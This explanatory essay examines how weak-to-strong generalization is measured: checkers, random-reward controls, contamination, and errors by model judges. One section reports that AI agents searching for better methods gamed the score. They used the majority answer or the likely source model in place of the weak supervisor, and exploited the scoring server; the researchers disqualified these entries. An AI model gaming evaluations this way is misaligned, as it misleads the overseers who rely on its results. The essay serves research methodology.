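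Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, but with the smallest supervisors they weren't much more accurate. Evidently, a student can disagree with a weak supervisor and still not find the right move.

Because small gaps between supervisor and student gave better results than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried training in stages, a method they call bootstrapping. The weak supervisor taught a slightly larger model, which taught a larger one, which taught the final student. Each stage used 50,000 new puzzles.

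Staged training raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The full sequence used more puzzles in total than naive fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gain, although each model trained on only 50,000.

In preliminary experiments, staging helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all when the models learned to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. PGR didn't fall with larger gaps on those tasks, which fits the explanation that staging helps when large gaps are the problem.

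Burns and colleagues also tried training the student only on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident. On chess and language tasks, this helped only when the labels were very poor, for instance 60% correct, and stopped helping when around 70% to 80% were correct. Filtering gave much larger gains in the later experiments on written maths solutions.

### A stored move and a winning move

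The chess checker compares the student's move with a stored one, so it works more like a maths checker than a proof checker. If two moves both force checkmate and the dataset stores only one, the student gets no credit for the other. This probably affects few puzzles, because puzzle collections usually avoid positions with several good moves. One stored answer is "Qxc1+", where the plus sign means check, and a checker that compares text exactly would reject "Qxc1", which is the same move.

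A checker can determine from the rules alone whether a move forces checkmate, but it has to consider every reply. For a mate in two, it makes the student's move and then confirms that, whatever the opponent plays, some next move gives checkmate. With about 30 legal moves in each position, it checks roughly 30 × 30 = 900 sequences. For a mate in five, the number is about 30⁸, or 650 billion, although a good search program can skip most of them.

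Many chess puzzles end in winning a piece or gaining an advantage, which a checker usually can't trace to the end of the game. A strong chess engine can estimate whether a move is good, but that estimate isn't a proof. Letting the student play out the position against an engine would give a definite result, but the result would also depend on the student's later moves and on how well the engine played.

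In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang and colleagues group game outcomes with formal proof checks as signals that don't require a person to judge each new answer. They add that such signals may still depend on references, rules or environments that people made. In the chess experiment, the score depended on the stored solutions as well as the rules.

### What an experiment with formal proofs would need

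A weak-to-strong experiment with proofs could start from carefully reviewed formal statements. A weak prover would write proofs for some of them, the strong student would train on those proofs, and Lean would score the student's proofs of new statements.

As with ordinary maths problems, the weak prover would have to solve a reasonable share, and the ceiling would have to be well above that. The corrected miniF2F test set looks suitable, since the weakest prover that Ospanov and colleagues tested solved 41.0% and the strongest 74.2%. VERINA's proof task would have been a poor choice in 2025, when even o3 proved only about nine of the 189 tasks in one attempt. A supervisor weaker than o3 would have given its student almost no correct proofs to learn from.

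Goedel-V2 wouldn't make a good student, however. Specialised provers usually learn from proofs that Lean has accepted, so they have had ground truth supervision on the skill the experiment is supposed to bring out. A general model would be a better choice, provided it knows enough Lean to write some proofs. Otherwise the weak supervisor would mostly be teaching it the language.

The experimenters would also have to keep Lean out of the student's training. Using it to discard the weak prover's failed proofs would amount to using an answer key, so naive fine-tuning would have to include them. A second student could train on only the proofs Lean accepts, to measure how much the failed ones reduce the student's performance.

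This restriction is rather artificial, because anyone with formal proofs can run Lean on them. Translating problems into formal statements may be a more realistic task for weak-to-strong research, since no program can decide whether a formal statement captures what a person meant. A weak model would translate problems into Lean, and a strong student would learn from its translations.

The gap in accuracy between existing translation models suggests that such an experiment is feasible. On the original miniF2F test set, experts approved 62.7% of Herald's translations and 90.6% of Kimina's. But to score the student, researchers would have to either have experts read its translations or prove the translations equivalent to reviewed references. The audit of CLEVER shows how carefully they would have to prepare those references.

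## Does a high score show that the weak supervision worked?

A high score doesn't by itself show that the weak supervision worked, because a checker passes any correct answer, however the student arrived at it. The student may have learned from its supervisor, but it may also have seen the problem during pretraining, needed only a hint about how to write its answers, or found a pattern in the dataset that reveals the answers. PGR rises in all of these cases. To find out what the supervisor contributed, experimenters have to repeat the training without it, or with its labels scrambled, and see how far the score falls.

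### Nine agents looking for a better method

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 produced a very high PGR, but it also revealed several ways to get a high PGR without any supervisor. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The student labels solutions in the maths and code testbeds and picks the better of two replies in the chat testbed, so it never writes a solution in any of the three.

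Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat testbed, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and the agents shared their findings and code. The workspaces contained no correct labels. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the agents' best method reached 0.97.

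The agents could request as many scores as they wanted, so the test set in effect served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The results on maths and code are better evidence, because the agents developed the methods on chat alone and the researchers changed only the training settings for the new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which are much worse for code than for maths.

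One method was also tested on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the chat testbed. So we can't tell from this test whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

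### Why maths and code stayed out of the search

The researchers limited the agents' search to the chat testbed because the agents had found ways to label maths and code solutions without using the weak supervisor or the student's abilities.

In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one. Suppose the testbed has ten solutions to a problem, and six give the answer 84 while the other four give four different answers. Marking the six as right and the rest as wrong will usually be correct, and it requires no mathematics. One agent noticed this, skipped the supervisor, and had the student always choose the most common answer.

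In code, the agents could label each solution by writing unit tests and running it against them. The researchers had used solutions from a variety of language models so that no single model's style would stand out, but an agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The agents also raised some scores by exploiting the scoring server and lucky training runs.

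Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. The usual safeguard, a second test set with different or harder problems, would not have caught them. Each testbed had one, such as AIME questions for maths, but methods that exploited the patterns in the maths and code data also did well on it. The solutions to the harder problems were presumably produced in much the same way and so contained the same patterns.

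Choosing the most common answer can be legitimate. In their maths experiments, Yang, Ma and Liu used the student's own majority answer to help build the training data. In a labelling dataset, however, the votes come from whichever models wrote the solutions, and if those models are stronger than the student, the labels benefit from their ability. Wen and colleagues don't report the PGR of this rule on its own, which makes the 0.94 on maths harder to interpret.

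### What the weak labels contributed

Even the legitimate methods may owe little to the supervisor. The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 starts by asking the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the two replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule:

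P(A is better, given the weak label) ∝ P(weak label, if A is better) × P(A is better, according to the student)

For example, the student may give reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time, chooses B. The weight for A is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so A gets 0.32/0.44, or 73%. The student then trains on a label that favours A, even though the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were right only half the time, A would get 80%, and the weak label would have no influence.

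If the student has no preference, however, B gets 60%, which only repeats the supervisor's figure. Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues explain that the model's own preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they drew out those preferences badly, since they asked only for a single letter, A or B, without any reasoning first.

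Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, without using any labels. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better", to help choose the student's training examples, and as the student's targets in a first round of training. A run with random labels would show how much of the 0.93 depends on the weak ones, but the researchers don't report such a run.

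They did try two baselines without a supervisor: a carefully optimised prompt, and training the student on labels derived from its own predictions. Most of the baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2. Simple ways of using the student's own predictions therefore don't explain the 0.97, though a more elaborate method may extract much more from them.

### Four examples and no training

When the student writes its own solutions, a few examples in the prompt can account for most of its score. Yang and colleagues found that their student, Llama2-70b, solved 12.36% of GSM8K problems with no examples in its prompt, or 18.35% when told to think step by step. With four solutions by the weak model, Gemma-2b, in its prompt, it solved 56.48%.

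The 70-billion-parameter model must have had most of its arithmetic ability already, because four solutions to grade-school problems, any of which might be wrong, can't have taught it. Unreadable answers probably don't explain the low starting score, because the researchers used a second prompt to extract each answer in the right form. With a ceiling of about 72% and a weak floor of 25.17%, prompting alone gives a PGR of 0.67. Choosing the four examples more carefully raised the score to 64.06%. Fine-tuning the student on solutions produced with those examples added less than one percentage point.

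Burns and colleagues saw something similar on seven of their language tasks. Prompts with five examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models they were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. This was true with both correct and weak labels.

Harder problems may need more than a prompt. On OlympicArena, Llama3-70b scored only 8.63% with four examples from its supervisor, which itself scored 11.82%.

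### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning allows a more drastic test, because experimenters can replace the rewards with coin tosses. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table gives their reported gains in percentage points and as a share of the gain from correct rewards.

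| What the training rewarded | Gain | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 26.0 | 89% |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 | 83% |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 74% |
| The right answer format | 13.8 | 47% |

The random rewards contained no information about the problems, but if they had come from a weak supervisor, the experimenters could have reported that it recovered 74% of the possible gain over the untrained student.

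*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the way GRPO limits each update. With a limit of 20%, for instance, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to about 6% before the update stops pushing it higher. For a token at 90%, the ceiling would be 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Because the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, even random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning by writing code, which happens to help with maths.

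This explanation is disputed. Gupta and Joshi describe work that finds the bias too small to matter and attributes the gains to the model's strength, since models outside the Qwen family have improved too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. A coding habit also can't explain why a Llama model improved with uninformative rewards in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), because the model almost never wrote code before or after training. It improved on only two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual.

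*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens in place of real problems. The results differed sharply between runs that put an instruction to solve a maths problem before the string and runs that didn't. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can evoke useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

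### Remembered test problems

A simpler explanation for part of the Qwen result is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

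One problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

This ability disappears on problems newer than the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, but none of the 30 from 2025 and none from LiveMathBench, a set released in 2025. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards also largely disappear on the 2025 AIME.

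Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that take a set number of steps to evaluate, so that the model could not rely on memory. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the pretraining data, is the main reason random rewards seemed to work. But random rewards could also fail here because long arithmetic is a narrow test, in which a coding or reasoning habit that helps with competition problems may be of little use.

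Further work hasn't settled this question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also be true of a question the model had learned to solve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that none of its training datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes leaked training problems unlikely but doesn't rule out leaked test problems.

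Prompt formatting can also inflate an apparent gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse on MATH-500 when its prompt uses the official chat template, which this version of the model hadn't been trained to follow. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that when a paper claims reinforcement learning improved reasoning, the gain should at least exceed what the same model achieves with a few examples in its prompt or a request to reason step by step, since neither requires training.

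Yuan, Xiao and colleagues found that long solutions with wrong final answers helped a student almost as much as the full set did. Their student was also Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it may have memorized some of the test problems, and writing longer or better formatted answers may have helped it recall them. Repeating the training on problems newer than the model would help to separate this explanation from theirs, that the student learned a better way of reasoning.

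### Labels without a supervisor

On some tasks a model needs no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model first labels every example itself. The procedure splits the examples into groups, trains a copy of the model on all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. Where labels contradict each other, as when two different answers to one problem are both labeled correct, it keeps the consistent combination to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then merges the new labels, retrains the model on them, and repeats the process.

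*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others have matched fine-tuning on correct labels using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. In weak-to-strong terms, they reach a PGR of 1 with no supervisor. The paper argues that such methods search for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model, and that this keeps the model from fitting arbitrary labels.

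These successes may depend on convenient datasets. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with properties that real tasks are likely to have. Some had a prominent feature that was unrelated to the truth. Others had far more examples of one label than the other, or questions with no correct answer. The irrelevant features hurt the performance of every prompting and probing method in the study, and the unbalanced labels hurt some of them. According to the paper, earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic, and such failures could go unnoticed in real use because nobody would have correct labels to compare with.

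### Two caveats in the original study

Burns and colleagues warned of two ways their results might look better than they should. The first, which they called pretraining leakage, is that their models learned from text in which people solve the same sorts of task, so the models already had human-level abilities to elicit. A superhuman model may have abilities that no text in its training data displays, and those could be harder to elicit.

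"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" showed with images that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for two much better vision models that had learned from images without any labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The students only had to choose a label, though, and nobody has shown the same for a model that writes proofs or programs.

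The other caveat is that the strong student did better than its supervisor partly because it was bad at copying the supervisor's mistakes. A future model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. To simulate this, the researchers added the weak label to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then easily copy its supervisor, and PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the method that had done best on these tasks, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

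Errors that the student can't predict have the opposite effect. In another test, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. An experimenter who simulates a weak supervisor by adding random mistakes to an answer key will therefore get better results than a real weak supervisor would give. The same could happen with written solutions in which someone has changed a number at random.

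### Is eliciting an existing ability enough?

Burns and colleagues argue that the weak supervisor doesn't need to teach the strong model anything new, only to elicit what it already knows. If a program is too complex for people to write or check, they can't teach a model to write it, but they might still get the model to use what it has learned elsewhere. On this view, Llama2-70b's jump from 18.35% to 56.48% is a success even though the student already had the ability.

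That is a fair answer about ability, but it doesn't cover memorized solutions, because remembering a published solution doesn't help with a problem nobody has solved. It also assumes that the supervisor elicited the ability. If replacing the supervisor's judgements with coin tosses brings out the same ability, those judgements contributed nothing, and the experiment has measured how easily the student can be prompted into doing maths.

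Maths benchmarks may be especially prone to this. Working towards the right answer is probably one of the things a pretrained model does most readily once it recognises a maths problem, so almost any training signal will help. The supervisor's job is harder when the wanted behaviour competes with a more prominent one, for example when the true answer to a question differs from the one most people would give. The supervisor then has to pick out the right behaviour, and random rewards would be as likely to strengthen the wrong one. The datasets with misleading features in *Three Concrete Challenges* are closer to that situation than GSM8K is.

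Some evidence suggests that weak supervision does add information. In the preference training of Yang and colleagues, the student improved when the pairs included the supervisor's solutions, but not when both solutions came from the student. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the student's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% on a model fine-tuned on weak labels, while full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on random labels, so part of the improvement might come from practice with the task format.

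### Controls

Researchers first need to find the best score the student can reach without a supervisor. That means trying several prompts, with and without a chat template, and at least one method in which the student trains on its own labels. Giving the student a few worked examples of unrelated problems in the required format would show how much of the gain from weak demonstrations comes from format alone.

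A random-label run keeps the training procedure but removes the information in the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor supplies rewards, the experimenters can shuffle them among the student's attempts, which keeps the share of rewarded attempts the same. If it supplies written solutions, they can pair each question with the supervisor's solution to a different question. The student would still see the supervisor's style and answer format, but not a solution to the question being asked.

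The majority answer is a stronger baseline, since it often comes close to an answer key. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a small Qwen model. Answers that came up very often were generally correct and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. A weak supervisor could be shown to help on these middle cases, where the student's own votes don't settle which answer is correct. In a labelling task, the experimenters should also count votes across the solutions in the dataset, because the agents exploited that rule.

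With these baselines, they can report how much of the remaining gap the supervisor closed:

supervisor's contribution = (student score − best baseline) / (strong ceiling − best baseline)

Suppose that a weak supervisor's rewards raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points, where correct rewards raise it by 29.1 and random rewards by 21.4. The weak supervisor has recovered 25/29.1, or 86%, of the gain from correct rewards if the baseline is the untrained model, but only (25 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 47%, if the baseline is the model trained on random rewards. Rewarding the model's own majority answer raises the score by 27.1 points, slightly more than the weak supervisor's rewards do.

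Test problems newer than the student rule out remembered answers, but they are scarce. Competitions supply only a few dozen a year, so one or two lucky answers can move the score by several points. Programs can generate unlimited problems, but mostly of simple kinds. If experimenters must use older problems, they can cut each one off partway and see whether the student completes it from memory. The results also need to hold for more than one family of models, since random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than they helped Llama or OLMo models. Wu and colleagues audited Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3, the family used for the student in the Anthropic experiment.

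A method needs testing in a domain that played no part in its development, on data put together differently. Harder problems from the same source aren't enough. If Wen and colleagues had searched for methods on maths and tested them only on AIME problems, picking the most common answer would have looked like weak-to-strong generalization.

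## How do a checker's errors change the measured recovery, compared with a judge's?

A checker that errs at the same rates for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model leaves PGR unchanged, even though it gets all three accuracies wrong. If the rates differ between the models, the measured PGR can be much too high or much too low. This is a bigger problem for model judges than for most checkers, because a judge's error rates depend heavily on which model's answers it grades.

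### Errors that cancel

Let p be a model's true accuracy, a the false-accept rate (the share of its wrong answers that pass) and b the false-reject rate (the share of its correct answers that fail). The answers that pass are the correct ones that the checker didn't reject, plus the wrong ones it let through:

measured accuracy = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If all three models have the same a and b, subtracting one measured accuracy from another removes the constant term a, and each measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. PGR is one difference divided by another, so this factor cancels.

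In the earlier example, the supervisor, student and ceiling model score 40%, 55% and 70%. With a checker that has a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the measured scores would be 44%, 56.75% and 69.5%. PGR is then 12.75/25.5 = 0.5, the same as its true value.

However, the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling has shrunk from 30 points to 25.5, so random noise affects the measured recovery slightly more. If a + b reached 1, the checker would pass right and wrong answers equally often, and the gap would disappear.

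### Errors that differ between models

The table starts from the same example and changes one error rate at a time, for the student alone or for the student and the ceiling model together.

| Change from a = 10%, b = 5% | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00 | 56.75 | 69.50 | 0.50 |
| Student's false accepts rise to 20% | 44.00 | 61.25 | 69.50 | 0.68 |
| Student's false rejects rise to 15% | 44.00 | 51.25 | 69.50 | 0.28 |
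| False rejects rise to 15% for student and ceiling | 44.00 | 51.25 | 62.50 | 0.39 |
| False accepts rise to 20% for student and ceiling | 44.00 | 61.25 | 72.50 | 0.61 |

The checker could accept more of the student's wrong answers if the student learned to exploit gaps in a weak model's tests and the scoring suite has the same gaps. It could reject more of the student's correct answers if the student learned from the supervisor to leave answers unboxed while the ceiling model learned to box its own.

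The fourth row corresponds to the finding by Huang and colleagues that rule-based maths checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models.

Test suites can do the opposite. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the original HumanEval tests passed 20 of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs but only one of Vicuna-7B's 146, counting a program as wrong if it failed the larger suite. A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so they fail fewer tests. We therefore can't assume that a weak supervisor and a strong student have the same false-accept rate when the suite is lax.

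A wrong reference answer affects only the models that would have solved the problem. If only the ceiling model can solve it, the error lowers the measured ceiling and raises PGR.

When only the student's rates differ, by Δa and Δb, the change in PGR is

[Δa(1 − S) − Δb·S] / [(1 − a − b)(C − W)]

where W, S and C are the true accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model. The gap C − W is in the denominator, so the same grading error does more damage when the gap is small. In the example, a grading error that adds one point to the student's score raises PGR by about 0.04. If the true gap were 4 points instead of 30, the same error would raise it by about 0.29.

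Experimenters can check for such differences by inspecting a sample of each model's outputs. If they find that the checker rejected five of 100 correct answers from the student, the estimated false-reject rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 points. That uncertainty amounts to about 0.05 of PGR in the example, but a standard error of 2 points would be far too large for an experiment with a 4-point gap.

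### A ceiling lowered in training

Errors in the training data change what the models learn. If the ceiling model trains on a checker's rewards and false rejects leave it at 65% instead of 70%, even a perfect test would give a PGR of 15/25, or 0.6. The student's score stays the same, because a naively fine-tuned student never uses the checker. To correct the PGR, the experimenters would have to retrain the ceiling model.

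Even a ceiling model trained on correct labels may miss questions that the supervisor gets right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues. On average, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. The researchers estimate that combining the ceiling model's knowledge with the supervisor's would give 89.2%.

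PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one. But reaching the higher ceiling would require knowing when to trust the supervisor over the strong model, so that ceiling is best treated as an upper limit.

### Noise from a small test set

Even with a perfect checker, there is sampling noise, because a different set of test questions would have given slightly different scores. This can change PGR considerably. In one of the MATH runs by Yang and colleagues, with Mistral-7b as the supervisor, the published scores and PGR values imply a weak floor of 13.6% and a strong ceiling of 17.8%, or 68 and 89 of the 500 test questions. The gap is only 21 questions, so each additional correct answer raises the student's PGR by about 5 percentage points.

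The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The best student after the filtering stage scored 14.8%, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, or 38 percentage points of PGR. Its PGR was 29%, compared with 19% for naive fine-tuning, a difference of only two questions. Yang and colleagues write that variations in PGR between supervisors "do not provide meaningful insights", and mostly report accuracy instead.

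The floor and the ceiling are noisy too. If each model answered a separate set of questions, the standard error (SE) of PGR would be approximately

SE(PGR) ≈ √[SE(S)² + (1 − PGR)²·SE(W)² + PGR²·SE(C)²] / (C − W)

For naive fine-tuning in the Mistral run, this gives a standard error of 0.48. A 95% confidence interval around the PGR of 0.19 would run from about −0.76 to 1.14, so the result would be compatible with both a student that did worse than its supervisor and one that passed the ceiling.

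Usually, though, all three models answer the same questions, and a paired calculation can use this. For question i, let wᵢ, sᵢ and cᵢ be 1 if the supervisor, student or ceiling model gets it right and 0 if not. Then calculate

dᵢ = sᵢ − (1 − PGR)·wᵢ − PGR·cᵢ

SE(PGR) ≈ (standard deviation of the dᵢ) / [(C − W)√n]

Only questions on which the three models disagree add noise, because dᵢ is zero when all three are right or all three are wrong. If the results of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would lower the standard error in the Mistral run from 0.48 to about 0.34. Doubling the number of test questions would give the same improvement, but pairing requires no extra testing.

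A larger gap reduces the standard error even more. In the example with scores of 40%, 55% and 70%, it would be only 0.09 on 500 questions without pairing.

These formulas become unreliable when the gap is small compared with its standard error, because PGR then divides by a number that could be close to zero. In the Mistral run, the gap is 4.2 points and its unpaired standard error is about 2.3 points. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty more realistically. Experimenters repeatedly draw test questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate PGR each time, keeping the three models' results on each question together. If the gap is near or below zero in many of these draws, PGR isn't a useful summary, and experimenters should report the accuracies instead.

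None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs. To measure that, the experimenters have to train the student several times.

### How a judge's errors vary

The formula for measured accuracy also applies to a model judge that marks answers right or wrong. But a judge's error rates can depend on an answer's style, how similar the model that wrote it is to the judge, and how capable that model is. A weak supervisor and a strong student may differ in all three.

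Goel and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that judges tend to favour verbose answers. A student that imitates a long-winded supervisor could score higher as a result, while a ceiling model trained on a dataset's terse solutions would not. PGR would then rise even though the student's answers were no better.

To study resemblance, Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The judges had no reference answers. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an accuracy that didn't depend on a judge. From these multiple-choice answers, the researchers calculated how similar each model was to each judge:

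similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simple version with right and wrong answers, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The study's measure also accounts for which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly.

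All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is expected, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation between similarity and score remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for multiple-choice accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

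Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Multiple-choice accuracy is also only a stand-in for the accuracy of the written answers that the judges graded. The finding is still worrying for weak-to-strong experiments because, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. A strong judge would therefore probably share more blind spots with the student and the ceiling model than with the weak supervisor, and accept more of their wrong answers. In the earlier example, that bias raised PGR from 0.50 to 0.61.

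A judge can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick which of two answers to a difficult maths problem was correct, as determined by a stored reference answer. Both answers came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed just by preferring one model's style.

The researchers trained nine judges (three base models, with three methods each) on answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers than on the older models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers from the start did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on the older ones.

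Some of the decline may come from harder problems. Singh and colleagues kept a problem only if the model had given both right and wrong answers to it, which removed many easy problems from the stronger models' sets. But in a weak-to-strong test, a strong student would also make its mistakes mostly on hard problems, so the judge would have the same difficulty. The study doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects, so we can't tell from it whether PGR would rise or fall.

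### A comparison with the wrong sign

Differences in a judge's error rates can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the letter of its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the ground truth.

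On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's. Some of the rejections may have been justified, because a model can choose the right option after faulty reasoning, but the scores were still a misleading measure of how often the models answered correctly.

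The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made nearly the same mistake, scoring Gemma 3 lower by 11.5 points. Judges evidently don't always favour models from their own family, so experimenters can't use family to predict the direction of the error.

On law, the judge's errors happened to cancel in the difference between the two models. Mistral Large gave them scores of 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, but they differed by 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6. Equal error rates, which produced the cancellation described earlier, would have shrunk the difference to less than half a point here. It stayed close to the true value because the judge accepted more of Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

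### Correcting a judge's scores

If the error rates are known, the formula for measured accuracy can be turned around to estimate the true one:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the student in the first example, this gives (0.5675 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.55. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for model judges, using error rates estimated from a sample of answers whose correctness is known (a calibration set).

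However, correcting all three scores with the same a and b doesn't change PGR, for the same reason that equal errors don't change it. The correction can make PGR more accurate only if the experimenters estimate a and b separately for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, which takes three sets of labelled answers.

Fiedler found that sharing one model's rates can make a comparison worse. Using the rates measured on Qwen's biology answers for both models moved Mistral Large's estimate of Gemma's advantage from −12.7 points to −33.0. Separate rates removed the strong bias but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, 1 − a − b was only about 0.09, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates about elevenfold.

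A method called PPI++ copes better with poor judges. It starts from the share of correct answers in a model's labelled sample and adjusts it by how differently the judge scores the rest:

estimate = labelled accuracy + λ × (judge's score on the test set − judge's score on the labelled sample)

Suppose 52% of the student's labelled answers are correct, and the judge passes 60% of the labelled answers and 64% of the unlabelled ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (64 − 60) = 54%. The method chooses λ to reduce the noise. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero, so with a useless judge the estimate is the accuracy on the labelled sample.

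PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparison, but it still estimated Gemma's biology advantage at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when the rates are high or differ between models.

### Using a checker to test a judge

Many writing tasks still need a judge because no checker can grade them. On tasks that both can grade, a checker is an easy way to measure the judge's errors.

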